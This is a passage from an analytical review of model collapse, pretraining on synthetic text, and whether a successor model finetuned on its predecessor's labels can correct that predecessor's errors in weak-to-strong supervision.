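Words are easier to preserve than facts, because a model can write a person's name and still give the wrong city for them. To test facts, Le invented 2,000 people, each living in one of 50 cities. The 200 best-known people appeared hundreds of times in a human-written corpus, the next 800 a few times each, and the last 1,000 about once. Le finetuned OPT-125m on this text and checked whether it gave the highest probability to each person's correct city.

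Some chains restarted from the original pretrained weights at every generation, and others inherited the previous model's weights. The table gives average accuracy in generations 6 to 10 for chains with 30% fresh text, with the share of outdated answers in brackets.

| Facts changing per generation | Restarted weights | Inherited weights | Restarted, entirely fresh text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.19 (0.00) | 0.65 (0.00) | 0.55 |
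| 10% | 0.18 (0.03) | 0.50 (0.08) | 0.53 |
| 40% | 0.12 (0.08) | 0.28 (0.21) | 0.53 |

When the weights were restarted and the facts didn't change, the chain knew only about a third as much as one trained entirely on fresh text. The chain also saw 70% less fresh text, so the gap doesn't measure only the harm from generated text. Le doesn't report how accurate a model trained on only that smaller amount of fresh text would be.

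When facts changed, the models often gave answers that used to be true. Le measured φ and σ in chains where no facts changed, then used the equations to predict accuracy and the share of outdated answers at each rate of change. For moderately common facts in chains with restarted weights, the predictions were off by an average of 0.023 for accuracy and 0.015 for outdated answers. The method didn't work for the best-known people, whose cities the models barely forgot, or for chains with inherited weights.

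Inherited weights helped a great deal when facts stayed the same, because each generation added new facts to those it already held. They also preserved facts that were no longer true. Inheritance did worse in an experiment on real research abstracts written after OPT-125m's pretraining. With 30% fresh text, chains with restarted weights gave rare words about 62% of the probability that a model trained on entirely fresh text gave them, and common words about 81%. Chains with inherited weights gave rare words only about 44%, and this was still falling. Whether inheritance preserves knowledge therefore depends on the material, and the tests on simple invented facts may overstate how well it would work in practice.

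A successor pretrained from random weights doesn't inherit its predecessor's weights or start from weights that have already learned from human text. Le trained chains of pretrained OPT-125m models on Wikipedia text with no fresh data. After ten generations, the corpus still had 59% of its rare words, whereas sampling alone would have left 33%. Le suggests that the pretrained weights kept supplying words the corpus had lost. A successor pretrained wholly on its predecessor's text would have no such source of lost words.

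### Filters that favour likely text

Developers usually filter generated text before training on it, often by scoring how natural or probable it looks. Le found that such filters can speed up the loss of rare content. In chains of OPT-125m models, only 5% of rare words remained after ten generations when Le kept the half of the text to which the current model assigned the highest probability, compared with 57% when Le kept a random half. The models' output also became more repetitive, with 267 distinct three-word sequences per 1,000 words instead of 940.

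Other filters had mixed results in the trigram chains based on Darwin:

| Filter | Rare-word coverage after 12 generations | Perplexity relative to the first model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 7.7 |
| Keep text the model itself finds likely | 0.24 | 7.9 |
| Keep text that a model of human writing finds likely | 0.02 | 11.2 |
| Keep text whose phrases match human writing | 0.03 | 107.5 |
| Keep text with more rare words | 0.56 | 12.3 |

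Even filtering text by its similarity to human text did not preserve rare words, because common phrases match human text best. Favouring rare words preserved more of them but also more mistakes, since garbled text contains unusual words too. A filter that checks whether a statement is true avoids this problem, but only when the checker knows the answer.

These figures come from filtering at every generation. Filtering once would presumably do less damage, but it could still remove the right answers that a predecessor gives only occasionally, such as those to the 20 misconception questions in the earlier 100-question example.

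### Where fresh text comes from

New text is useful to a successor only if the people who wrote it found things out for themselves. Le models what happens when people can ask the current model instead. A right answer is worth 1, finding it out takes effort worth c, and asking takes almost no effort. People who find out receive 1 − c on average, and people who ask receive a, the model's accuracy. If asking has the higher payoff, more people ask and fewer write anything new, so the next model is less accurate. The process settles where a = 1 − c. If c is 0.3, the model ends up 70% accurate, and people are no better off than they were without it.

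If copying is perfect and 5% of facts change each generation, about 12% of the training text must come from people who found out the facts for themselves. If models write 60% of the text directly, about 31% of people must do this to supply that 12%. Imperfect copying raises the requirement and makes some fresh text necessary even if no facts change.

The strict result that nobody benefits depends on everyone having the same costs. If costs differ, people who find learning hardest gain from the language model. A low cost of checking answers helps more. Le calculates that accuracy settles at about 93% if people can check an answer at a cost of 0.05 and look it up only when it is wrong. This part of the paper is a mathematical model with simulations, and Le hasn't tested it with trained language models or real users.

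If a person copies a boiling point from the predecessor's answer onto a web page, the page is human-written but the boiling point still comes from the predecessor. Counting human-written documents can therefore overestimate how much independent knowledge the successor's training corpus contains.

### One copy and many copies

Most of the large losses above come from chains of about ten models. When a predecessor writes the corpus for one successor, there is only one generation of training on model-written text, and the evidence about losses in that first generation is more limited and more mixed.

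In Le's chain of OPT-125m models trained without fresh text, the first generated corpus contained 75% of the original's rare words. Sampling alone would have left 78%, so most of this loss came from the corpus's limited size, and a larger corpus would probably have reduced it. A tiny transformer that wrote one character at a time did much worse because it misspelled most rare words in its first generation. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues replaced the training data of a model that generates the shapes of molecules, most of the damage similarly came with the first copy.

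Theoretical results on average error are more reassuring. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (Dey and Donoho, 2024) cites an earlier result that one synthetic copy of a dataset usually doubles the variance of a statistical estimate, as in the regression example. The variance grows further only if the copying continues. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (Wu, Zhou and Su, 2026) defines collapse as error significantly above what the same amount of real data would give. It proves, for a range of statistical models, that a model does not collapse if it learns only from a stable source that itself learned from real data. A predecessor that has finished training is such a source. A model that keeps retraining on its own output with no outside data does collapse.

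Early generations can even look better by some measures. Guo, Wu and Yiu (*Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, 2026) ran ten generations with LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B, the largest models in these multi-generation experiments. They measured how consistently sentences with similar meanings had similar grammar. This consistency rose for the first three generations, then fell. Rarer constructions disappeared before common ones. A developer who tested only the first successor on regular, common language might therefore see an improvement.

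Shumailov, Gerstgrasser and Le used language models with at most 125 million parameters. Guo and colleagues used models with seven billion, and also restarted from weights pretrained on human text. A larger predecessor would learn more rare facts, and a corpus of trillions of tokens would give it many more chances to mention them, so sampling loss would affect only much rarer facts than in these experiments. The predecessor would still fail to learn some facts.

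Collapse studies also use the same kind of model at every generation. A real successor would usually be more capable than its predecessor, so it might have learned facts from the original human text that the predecessor missed. The studies don't measure the loss of these facts, because they compare each model with the first one rather than with a more capable model trained on the same human text.

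### Why a small average loss can matter

Suppose a test has 9,000 questions about common facts and 1,000 about rare ones. Ignoring lucky guesses, the predecessor correctly answers all the common questions and 400 of the rare ones, so it scores 94%. A more capable successor trained on the original human text would correctly answer all the common questions and 600 of the rare ones, including 250 that the predecessor can't answer. Suppose instead that the developer trains the successor only on text the predecessor wrote from memory, and that this text preserves 75% of the predecessor's 400 rare facts, the same share of rare words that survived the first copy in Le's experiment.

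| | Common facts known | Rare facts known | Score | Predecessor's errors it could correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predecessor | 9,000 | 400 | 94% | none |
| Successor trained on human text | 9,000 | 600 | 96% | 250 |
| Successor trained on the predecessor's text | 9,000 | 300 | 93% | none |

The two successors' scores differ by only three percentage points, and a test with fewer rare questions would show an even smaller difference. But the successor trained on the predecessor's text has lost every fact it could have used to correct its supervisor. It knows 100 fewer rare facts than the predecessor. A longer corpus or the predecessor's labels might restore those, but neither could restore the 250 facts that the predecessor never learned.

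Including some human text in the corpus would restore part of this advantage. If 10% of the corpus were human text and covered 15% of the 250 missing facts, as it did for rare words in Le's Darwin experiment, the successor could correct up to about 38 of its predecessor's errors. This assumes that the successor learns each fact from very few mentions and that the predecessor's text doesn't contradict those facts too often.

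## What models pretrained mostly on synthetic text know

Most of the synthetic text that developers describe publicly is based on source documents, and what a model learns from it depends on those documents.

### Three kinds of synthetic corpus

| Kind of corpus | What the generator works from | Where the facts come from |
|---|---|---|
| Text from memory | A topic, keyword or outline | The generator |
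| Rephrased web pages | Each page of a large web crawl | The web pages |
| Text from chosen documents | Passages from a small, selected collection | The selected documents |

The successor gets all of its knowledge through the predecessor only when the predecessor writes the text from memory. The other two kinds of synthetic text are both grounded generation, in which the predecessor works from source documents, and they differ mainly in breadth. Rephrasing produces a few new versions of each of a huge number of pages, while expanding chosen documents turns each passage into many questions, answers and exercises.

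In practice the categories overlap. A generator that rewrites a page about a chemical compound may add a boiling point it learned in training, or misstate the one on the page. It also selects what to keep from the source and supplies any reasoning the source doesn't contain.

### Web text, rephrased text and generated textbooks

The largest comparison of these kinds of text is *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, by a team mostly from Meta and Virginia Tech. They trained more than 1,000 language models of 100 million to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. The human text was unfiltered web pages from the public archive Common Crawl. Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model, wrote the synthetic text in three forms:

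- web pages rewritten in a clear, encyclopedic style
- web pages rewritten as questions and answers
- textbooks with several chapters, written around keywords and outlines taken from web pages.

Of these, the textbooks are closest to text the generator writes from memory, because a keyword sets the topic but supplies few facts.

The team measured each model's loss on held-out writing from 14 varied sources and on Wikipedia articles. Training on rephrased text alone was no faster than training on web text, and the team projected that it would do worse than web text for larger models. Mixtures did much better. With large amounts of data, models trained on one third rephrased text and two thirds web text reached a given loss five to ten times as fast as models trained on web text alone.

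Training on textbooks alone gave notably higher loss than training on web text, especially when there was little data. A mixture with one third textbooks gave lower loss than pure web text after about 20 billion tokens, but with two thirds textbooks the loss stayed higher.

The team then trained about 400 more models to look for the best proportions. For encyclopedic rephrasing, the best share was consistently about 30%. For questions and answers, it fell from about 50% in the smallest runs toward 30% in the largest. For textbooks, it was often below 5% in small runs and rose with scale, though it generally stayed below the share for rephrased text. The 30% figure is approximate because the team tested no shares between 20% and 50% in this search.

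A more capable generator did not always produce better training text. The team had Llama 3 models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters rephrase the same pages, then trained a one-billion-parameter student on mixtures containing up to 20% rephrased text. The 8B model's text was better than the 3B model's. The 70B model's text was no better than the 8B model's in question-and-answer form, and worse in encyclopedic form. This would make sense if the facts come from the page, because a larger generator's extra knowledge would then add little. The team didn't repeat the test with textbooks, where the generator's own knowledge should matter most.

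The team considers the textbook results largely consistent with predictions of model collapse. But the formula they fitted to all their runs projects that, with unlimited data and model size, textbooks alone would reach a lower loss than web text alone. That is a long extrapolation from models of at most three billion parameters, and a filtered web corpus would have been harder to beat. The experiment is also a weak test of how well models learn rare facts, since these contribute little to average loss.

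### SYNTH

SYNTH, the corpus introduced in *It's All Training* (September 2026), contains no web text. A team from the company PleIAs and several European universities built it in three steps.

1. They collected 58,698 Wikipedia articles. About 50,000 are on a list of "vital" articles that Wikipedia's editors maintain, and the rest cover law, medicine and chemistry. The team added several thousand Wikibooks pages, mostly on cooking, and 130 other documents.
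2. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a large Google model, wrote about 133 million tokens of examples. The team used these to finetune smaller generators, including one based on Gemma 3 12B.
3. The generators expanded each passage about a hundredfold into varied questions, with reasoning and an answer for each. They wrote the answers with the passage and a closely related one in view. About a fifth of the questions called for a refusal, a correction or a hedged answer.

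The finished corpus has almost 80 billion tokens and also includes arithmetic, editing and creative writing. The team trained four models on it, with 56 million to 13 billion parameters. The largest is a mixture-of-experts model that uses about one billion of its parameters for each token.

The team also trained two 600-million-parameter models that differed from their own only in pretraining text, to separate the effect of the text from that of the model's design. Neither could produce valid multiple-choice answers at first, so the team finetuned both on conversations and practice questions. The table gives average accuracy.

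| Pretraining text | 22 multiple-choice tests | 8 open-ended tests |
|---|---|---|
| English Wikipedia | 26.1% | 10.2% |
| Educational PDFs from the web | 25.1% | 13.5% |
| SYNTH | 42.2% | 24.3% |

The first row is the most interesting because the model trained on English Wikipedia could use fewer facts than the one trained on SYNTH, even though Wikipedia presumably contains nearly all the facts in SYNTH's source articles and many more. The Wikipedia model's multiple-choice score is about what guessing among four options would give, so some of the gap must reflect its difficulty with the format. A longer finetuning stage might have narrowed the gap. Each model is also a single run.

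Removing the written-out reasoning from SYNTH's training text lowered accuracy from 45% to 35% on a nuclear engineering test and from 42.6% to 33.5% on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Recall of facts barely changed. The generators wrote the reasoning in SYNTH using facts from Wikipedia. A corpus like this could therefore give a successor knowledge that doesn't depend on its predecessor, such as boiling points, and still teach it to reason the way its predecessor does, including the same mistakes.

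### Precision and coverage

A model's factual precision is the share of its checkable claims that are true, and its coverage is how much it knows. A model that states only the capitals of large countries could have perfect precision and almost no coverage. To correct its supervisor, a student needs enough coverage to know something the supervisor doesn't. It also needs precision, because otherwise its disagreements are as likely to be its own mistakes as the supervisor's.

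The SYNTH team measured precision by asking models what they knew about 500 subjects from the source articles. A separate model split each answer into claims and checked them against Wikipedia. Of the claims that Wikipedia supported or contradicted, the 600-million-parameter SYNTH model got 79.3% right. Qwen3-0.6B, a model of similar size trained on about 200 times as many tokens, got 65.7% right.

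The SYNTH mixture-of-experts model scored 81.7% on precision, against 82.6% for OLMoE and 82.9% for DeepSeek-MoE. These differences are within the margin of error, but the team's claim to lead on precision at every size is still slightly too strong. The SYNTH model did make fewer claims that could not be confirmed or refuted from Wikipedia.

This test also favours SYNTH, since the subjects come from articles that SYNTH repeats many times. The team therefore asked about 600 other subjects, all with good Wikipedia articles that SYNTH doesn't use. They compared the results with those of OLMoE, which has a similar number of active parameters and was trained mostly on web text.

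| Model | Subjects | Declined to answer | Precision when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| SYNTH mixture-of-experts | In SYNTH's articles | 20% | 82% |
| SYNTH mixture-of-experts | Not in SYNTH's articles | 67% | 62% |
| OLMoE | In SYNTH's articles | 1% | 83% |
| OLMoE | Not in SYNTH's articles | 7% | 81% |

These percentages understate the difference in coverage. Across the 600 unfamiliar subjects, the SYNTH model's attempted answers contained 960 claims that Wikipedia supported, while OLMoE's contained 10,581. Part of the reason is that OLMoE wrote longer answers and had trained on about 100 times as many tokens, so the ratio doesn't measure the effect of synthetic text alone.

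The SYNTH model usually declined to answer when it lacked the relevant knowledge, which is better than inventing an answer. But a student without that knowledge has no basis for rejecting a wrong label. On topics outside its source articles, a model like this would probably have to accept whatever labels its supervisor gave it.

Ordinary benchmarks show the same limit less clearly. The 600-million-parameter SYNTH model was only 4.7 points behind Qwen3-0.6B on the multiple-choice average and 0.7 points behind on open-ended questions. It was much further behind on tests that depend on broad web knowledge, such as the science test ARC-Challenge. It scored 1.9% on SimpleQA, which asks short questions about obscure facts. The team acknowledges that the source articles strictly limit what the models can know.

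Adding source documents can raise that limit. The team used the same method to make telecommunications training text and finetuned the 600-million-parameter model on it. On 50 questions graded by Claude Opus 4.5, the model scored 27.8 out of 100 before this training, 58.7 after training on text made from Wikipedia articles, and 67.8 when the sources also included technical standards. The test is small, but it suggests that what the model knows depends on which documents the text was made from.

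### Facts that rewriting leaves out

Grounded generation can also lose facts that are in the source. In *AFCS*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) at Tencent measured how many facts were lost under different ways of turning the same 6.7 million Wikipedia articles into training text. WRAP and Nemotron-CC, two established rephrasing methods, give the generator a passage without specifying which facts to include. Wang and colleagues' method first lists the individual facts in an article, then prompts the generator for text that states each one. The same generator, Qwen3-30B-A3B, did the listing, checking and writing.

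They then had another model check which of the source's facts a reader could recover exactly from the synthetic text.

| Facts recoverable from the synthetic text | WRAP | Nemotron-CC | One fact at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| All articles | 73.0% | 77.0% | 85.1% |
| Articles with 100 or more facts | 61.2% | 66.5% | 82.5% |

The rephrasing methods tended to drop table rows, list items, and people and places that an article mentions only in passing. They also made dates vaguer, for example by keeping only the year. So even when the predecessor is given the right page, roughly a quarter of the facts on it may not reach the successor. The lost facts are mostly minor details, which the predecessor is also less likely to reproduce without the page, so rephrasing may remove a disproportionate share of what the successor would have learned independently of the predecessor's knowledge.

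Wang and colleagues also tested what models learned from each kind of text. They continued pretraining the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 and an unnamed 32-billion-parameter model. The table gives accuracy on PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and works of varying popularity.

| Text used for further pretraining | 7B model | 32B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.1% | 29.2% |
| Original Wikipedia articles | 25.2% | 32.0% |
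| WRAP | 25.7% | 32.5% |
| Nemotron-CC | 26.4% | 33.0% |
| One fact at a time | 29.8% | 37.2% |

Models learned more from the text that stated one fact at a time than from the articles themselves. The 7B model improved mostly on less popular subjects. On subjects whose Wikipedia pages had 100 to 1,000 views a month, accuracy rose from 11.6% to 20.6%, compared with 14.7% for either rephrasing method. On subjects with more than 10,000 views, accuracy fell from 50.6% to 49.9%.

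This is evidence against the premise that a successor trained on its predecessor's text must lack independent knowledge. Although the 32B student was slightly larger than the model that wrote its text, it learned rare facts better from that text than from human writing. But both students had already gone through ordinary pretraining, so the experiment doesn't show that such text could replace a web corpus from the start.

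A model can't always recall a fact stated in its corpus. The source articles contained the answers to 55.5% of the questions in SimpleQA Verified, a corrected version of SimpleQA. After training on the one-fact-at-a-time text, the 7B model answered 6.2% of the questions correctly. Given 64 attempts per question, it got at least one right answer on 37.5% of them. Some of those were lucky guesses, and the model had already reached 29.6% with 64 attempts before this training. Still, much of what a model has read seems to be hard for it to recall, and labels from a supervisor might help it recall some of that.

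### The Phi models

Microsoft's Phi models are the best-known attempt to pretrain on synthetic text. Phi-1.5 (2023), with 1.3 billion parameters, trained mostly on generated textbooks and matched the benchmark scores of much larger models. Later versions brought back selected web text. Microsoft trained Phi-3 first on filtered web pages and then mainly on synthetic text.

*Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Eldan and colleagues, 2024) says that a 14-billion-parameter successor "substantially surpasses" its teacher, OpenAI's GPT-4o, on science and technology questions. The paper's results support this claim on tests of graduate-level science and competition mathematics, but not on general knowledge.

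| Test | Phi-4 | GPT-4o | Phi-3, 14B | Qwen 2.5, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (science) | 56.1 | 50.6 | 31.2 | 42.9 |
| MATH (mathematics) | 80.4 | 74.6 | 44.6 | 75.6 |
| MMLU (57 academic subjects) | 84.8 | 88.1 | 77.9 | 79.9 |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 3.0 | 39.4 | 7.6 | 5.4 |

Leaked test questions probably don't explain the mathematics result. Phi-4 also did better than much larger models on competition problems that appeared in November 2024, after the team had finished collecting its data.

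Phi-4 shows that a student can beat its teacher at technical questions, but not that it can do so from the teacher's knowledge alone. It also learned from web pages, books, academic papers and human-written code. Its developers ran generated programs to see whether they worked, which added information from outside the teacher. When a collected question had no reliable solution, they generated several answers and used the most common one. GPT-4o was tested without this voting, which corrects occasional mistakes but not consistent ones.

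The SimpleQA score is not as bad as it looks. GPT-4o is presumably much larger, and the other 14-billion-parameter models in the table also scored below 8%. The developers' final training also included examples meant to discourage invented answers, and a model that declines when it is unsure will get fewer answers right by guessing.

Two of Abdin and colleagues' smaller experiments provide better evidence about lost knowledge. In one, they trained 13-billion-parameter models without any original web pages and compared them with Phi-3.

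| Change from Phi-3, in points | Synthetic text only | Half synthetic, half rewritten web pages |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | +12.1 | +13.3 |
| MATH | +4.9 | +8.1 |
| MMLU | +0.8 | +0.3 |
| TriviaQA (general trivia) | −14.8 | −7.7 |

The models did as well or better on nearly every test except trivia, where rewritten pages recovered about half of the loss. The developers started much of the text in the "synthetic text only" column from passages in books, code and web pages, so even that text didn't come purely from a model's memory. They turned those passages into exercises and discussions designed to teach reasoning, which presumably left out many of the facts.

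The other experiment varied three quarters of the training mix for 7-billion-parameter models. A mix of synthetic text and original web pages scored 9.9 points higher on TriviaQA than synthetic text without web pages. Replacing the web pages with rewritten ones brought no benefit, which conflicts with the result for the larger models. The researchers trained the smaller models on only a trillion tokens, so these models may not have seen the rewritten pages often enough. In both experiments, though, trivia was where models without original web text fell clearly behind. To improve knowledge, the researchers chose a final mix with more web text than the mixes that scored best on average.

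SYNTH's models show a similar pattern two years later, doing well for their size on most tests and poorly on broad knowledge.

### What developers disclose

The Phi-4 report gives an unusually full account of a pretraining mix.

| Source | Share of training tokens | Distinct tokens | Passes through the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 40% | 290 billion | 13.8 |
| Rewritten web pages | 15% | 290 billion | 5.2 |
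| Web pages | 15% | 1.3 trillion | 1.2 |
| Code, partly synthetic | 20% | 820 billion | 2.4 |
| Books, academic papers and similar | 10% | 580 billion | 1.7 |

Model-written text made up at least 55% of Phi-4's pretraining data, counting repeats, but only about 18% of the distinct text, or somewhat more if synthetic code is included. The difference matters for independence because a model pretrained mostly on synthetic text can still have been trained on a great deal of human text, although a rare fact on a single web page would have come up only about once.

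Synthetic text made up about 40% of the mix for Trinity Large, most of it rephrased web pages.

Developers of most other large models don't disclose the share. *It's All Training* lists recent models from MiniMax, Moonshot AI's Kimi team and NVIDIA among those that rely on some form of rephrasing, but doesn't say how much. Anthropic gives no proportion for Claude Sonnet 5.5 either. OpenAI's position is known mainly from interviews. According to a summary in Forward Future's *Inside GPT-5*, Mark Chen of OpenAI described a turn toward high-quality text generated by models, especially for programming. The summary is a newsletter's paraphrase, which is weak evidence, and it doesn't give a share or say whether earlier GPT models wrote text for GPT-5.

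Phi-4 is the closest documented match to a successor whose predecessor both wrote its corpus and supervised it. Its teacher, GPT-4o, influenced both its pretraining text and its later labels. After pretraining, the developers collected about 850,000 pairs of replies from GPT-4o, another GPT-4 model and Phi-4 itself, and GPT-4o chose the better reply in each pair. But Phi-4 was smaller than GPT-4o and knew far fewer obscure facts, while a successor would normally be more capable than its predecessor. The developers also didn't train a comparison model on text from another source with the same labels, so their results can't show how much the shared teacher limited what Phi-4 could correct.

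## Supervising a successor that was pretrained on its supervisor's text

A developer who finetunes a successor on its predecessor's labels wants it to learn to answer correctly. But the labels fit another rule even better, which is to answer as the predecessor would. The two rules differ only on questions the predecessor gets wrong, and the successor improves on its predecessor only if it learns the intended rule.

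### What the student finds plausible before it sees labels

EleutherAI, a research group that repeated the 2023 language experiments with open models, explains weak-to-strong generalization as Bayesian reasoning. Bayesian reasoning compares rules by combining each rule's prior, which is its probability before any labels are seen, with how well the rule predicts the labels. In this account, the labels favor imitating the supervisor, because imitation predicts the wrong labels too, but the student starts with a higher prior for the truth. The student corrects a label when that prior outweighs the evidence from the labels.

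Suppose the predecessor labels 1,000 yes/no questions and gets 800 right. A student that learns the true answers has to treat the 200 wrong labels as random errors. It gives each right label a probability of 0.8 and each wrong one a probability of 0.2, so encoding takes 0.32 bits for a right label and 2.32 bits for a wrong one, or about 722 bits in total. A student that predicts the predecessor perfectly needs no bits to encode the labels. The labels therefore favour imitation by about 722 bits, and the prior has to favour the true answers by more than that to outweigh them.

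The student can still learn to give true answers instead of imitating its predecessor, because a rule that takes many bits to state has a low prior. If the 200 mistakes follow no pattern that the student already represents, it has to memorise them one by one. That takes about 717 bits, nearly as many as imitation saves, and the memorised mistakes don't help it predict the predecessor's answers to new questions. But if the student already represents the predecessor's habits, a few bits are enough to select "answer as this author would", and the labels then make imitation far more probable than answering truthfully.

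Real training only resembles this calculation, because a neural network does not compare rules explicitly and its prior is whatever the pretrained weights make easy to learn.

A corpus written by the predecessor can move that prior toward the mistake in two ways. It can make the truth less plausible, by omitting the right boiling point or repeating the wrong one. It can also make imitation easier, because the successor learns to predict the predecessor's text during pretraining. This can happen even if the successor also learns the right figure, as it would from a corpus that included every human chemistry handbook alongside a great deal of the predecessor's writing.

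*Weak-To-Strong Generalization*, a 2025 LessWrong post, makes a similar argument. It asks why a strong student wouldn't just learn to copy its weak supervisor, since a strong enough student should be able to represent the supervisor exactly. The post answers that the student may need to be much stronger than the supervisor to do this, just as a computer needs far more power than an old games console to emulate it faithfully. But it argues that GPT-4 could easily have learned to mimic a finetuned GPT-2 supervisor if GPT-4's pretraining data had contained a lot of text from that supervisor. This is a conjecture, and the post treats how quickly any breakdown would happen as an empirical question.

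The post also suggests, as a remedy, capping the total weight of the supervisor's labels as evidence. With a cap of 50 bits, a student whose prior favoured the truth by more than 50 bits would keep favouring the truth however many labels it saw. The cap would not help a successor whose corpus had left it without such a prior.

In *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025) extend Somerstep's earlier mixture model, in which weak labels help the student choose between answering like a careful chemist or a careless one. They prove that more data cannot remove the error that ordinary finetuning leaves. Label refinement, in which the student sees some weakly labeled examples and writes new labels, has the same problem because the student sometimes infers the wrong way of answering from the flawed examples.

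Their model assumes that the pretrained student has not learned the exact bias in the labels. A successor pretrained on its predecessor's text might have learned it well. In principle this could help, just as someone who knows that a thermometer reads three degrees too high can subtract three. But ordinary finetuning rewards the successor for reproducing the biased labels. And if its corpus contained only the predecessor's text, nothing in it would reveal the bias.

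### Imitation saliency

Burns and colleagues warned in 2023 that their experiments might understate the risk of a student model imitating its supervisor. A future model trained on human text will be good at predicting what people think and say, so it may find it easy to answer as its human supervisors would. The student models in the experiments had no comparable training in predicting small language models. Burns and colleagues called this difference imitation saliency.

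"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" uses weak models supervising strong ones as an analogy for a future in which humans supervise models more capable than themselves. Those models will probably have been pretrained on human text, so a successor pretrained on its predecessor's text makes the analogy closer. It is still imperfect, because human text comes from many authors who correct and contradict one another, while the predecessor's text comes from a single model.

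Burns and colleagues measured how often a student gave the same answer as its supervisor on test questions. With ordinary finetuning, agreement was high on every task and often exceeded the supervisor's accuracy. When it did, the student must have copied or shared some of the supervisor's mistakes, because a student that agreed only with right answers could not agree more often than the supervisor was right.

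Student size and training length had different effects:

- **Size.** Larger students agreed less with their supervisors' errors than smaller ones did, even though they had more capacity to fit them. The trend was especially strong on questions the supervisor got wrong.
- **Training length.** When the student was much larger than its supervisor, accuracy often rose at first and then fell, well before the student had gone through the training data once.

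Stopping at the best moment would have raised PGR by 15 percentage points on the language tasks and about 5 points on reward modelling, compared with training to the end. A developer can find that moment only by checking against correct answers, which would defeat the purpose of weak supervision. The auxiliary confidence loss improved results without using correct answers, mainly by making students copy fewer mistakes. In a few settings, the student matched the correct answers more often than it matched the labels it had trained on.

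The trend with size is encouraging, but it comes from students that never trained on their supervisors' writing. Larger models are usually better at predicting any text they train on, so a large successor might represent its predecessor's mistakes especially well. Nobody has measured which effect would be stronger.

### What happens when mistakes are easy to predict

Burns and colleagues also varied how easily the student could reproduce the supervisor's errors. They trained linear classifiers on a model's internal representation of science questions, which is a long list of numbers. The supervisor used only the first part of the list. The student used the whole list, so it could reproduce anything the supervisor did, and it barely improved on the supervisor.

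They then replaced the supervisor's labels with correct ones and flipped enough of them at random to match the supervisor's accuracy. Students trained on these labels became much more accurate than the labels, because random flips follow no rule a student could learn.

The most informative case combines systematic and random errors. The team took labels from a supervisor that used 300 of the numbers, then randomly flipped some of the labels. The student recovered roughly the supervisor's accuracy before the flips, so it removed the random errors and kept the systematic ones. A successor that had learned its predecessor's misconceptions in pretraining might well do the same.

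The most extreme test included the supervisor's answer in the student's prompt. Average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002 with ordinary finetuning, and from about 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence loss, though some tasks still showed a real gain with that loss. This is a worst case, because a successor would have to predict its predecessor's answer without seeing it in the prompt.

*Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) gives a theoretical reason why a supervisor's accuracy is a poor guide to its student's. In the paper's linear model, as in the misfit theorem, a student inherits the errors it can represent and filters out the rest. Li and Cai construct two cases where the supervisor's average squared error is 5. The student's error is 6 when it can represent the supervisor's largest errors and 3 when it can't. The same labels could therefore be good training for one successor and bad for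 another, and pretraining text is one thing that would make the two successors differ.

### Three successors with the same supervisor

Suppose three successors differ only in their pretraining text. All are more capable than the predecessor and learn from the same labels on 1,000 questions. Each question has many possible answers, so lucky guesses are rare. The predecessor gets 200 questions wrong, for four kinds of reasons.

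| Why the label is wrong | Labels | Human corpus | Grounded corpus | Corpus from memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A slip on a question the predecessor usually gets right | 40 | Can correct | Can correct | Can correct |
| A fact the predecessor lacks or has wrong, though human documents state it correctly | 100 | Can correct if it learned the fact | Can correct if the source has the fact and the rewriting keeps it | Generally can't correct |
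| A wrong conclusion from facts the predecessor has right | 30 | Can correct some | Can correct some | Can correct some |
| A mistake that most human documents also make | 30 | Rarely | Rarely | Rarely |

The successor trained on a human corpus has the best chance of correcting factual errors, but it won't have learned every fact it read. Suppose it learned 60 of the 100. It may also share many of the predecessor's mistakes, as the students did in Goel and colleagues' experiment. The last row of the table is hard for every successor because each has read some of the same text as the predecessor.

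The predecessor produces the grounded corpus by rewriting the same human documents. The better of the two rephrasing methods in Wang and colleagues' study kept 77% of the facts. At that rate, the successor could correct about 46 of the factual errors. That is probably optimistic, because the facts that rewriting drops are often ones the predecessor doesn't know. The result depends even more on how many documents the developer includes. With a narrow selection like SYNTH's, the successor would have little basis for correcting labels on other subjects.

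Grounding could both keep the truth available and make the predecessor's errors harder to imitate, though this is speculative. Because the predecessor mostly copies figures from its sources, its grounded text seldom contains the mistakes it would make from memory. The successor therefore learns the predecessor's style and ways of reasoning but gets little practice at predicting its factual errors. If the predecessor then writes finetuning labels from memory, they would contain mistakes that are relatively hard for this successor to imitate.

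If the predecessor writes the corpus from memory, the successor can correct slips, because the right answer is more common in the text. It generally can't correct the 100 factual errors. For some of them, the corpus repeats the wrong answer that later appears in the labels.

Suppose each successor could also correct 10 of the 30 wrong conclusions and none of the mistakes common in human text. The successor would then correct 110 labels in total if trained on the human corpus, 96 if trained on the grounded corpus and 50 if trained on the corpus from memory. Of those 50, 40 are slips, which disappear before finetuning if the developer samples many answers to each question and uses the most common answer as the label. The predecessor's labels are then right on 840 questions, and the successor trained on the corpus from memory can correct only 10 wrong conclusions.

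These totals are upper limits. A successor that could correct a label may still learn to copy it.

### Why the gap measure fails

PGR is the weak-to-strong gain divided by the gap between the supervisor's accuracy and the student's ceiling. In the example, the predecessor scores 84% without its slips. If the successors keep everything else the predecessor learned, their ceilings are 91%, 89.6% and 85%. The table shows the results if each successor achieves about 60% of its possible gain, along with two worse cases for the corpus written from memory.

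| Pretraining corpus | Ceiling | Student | Gain over the 84% supervisor | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 91.0% | 88.2% | 4.2 points | 0.6 |
| Grounded | 89.6% | 87.4% | 3.4 points | 0.6 |
| From memory | 85.0% | 84.6% | 0.6 points | 0.6 |
| From memory, no better conclusions | 84.0% | 84.0% | 0 points | undefined |
| From memory, some facts lost | 83.0% | 82.0% | −2.0 points | 2.0 |

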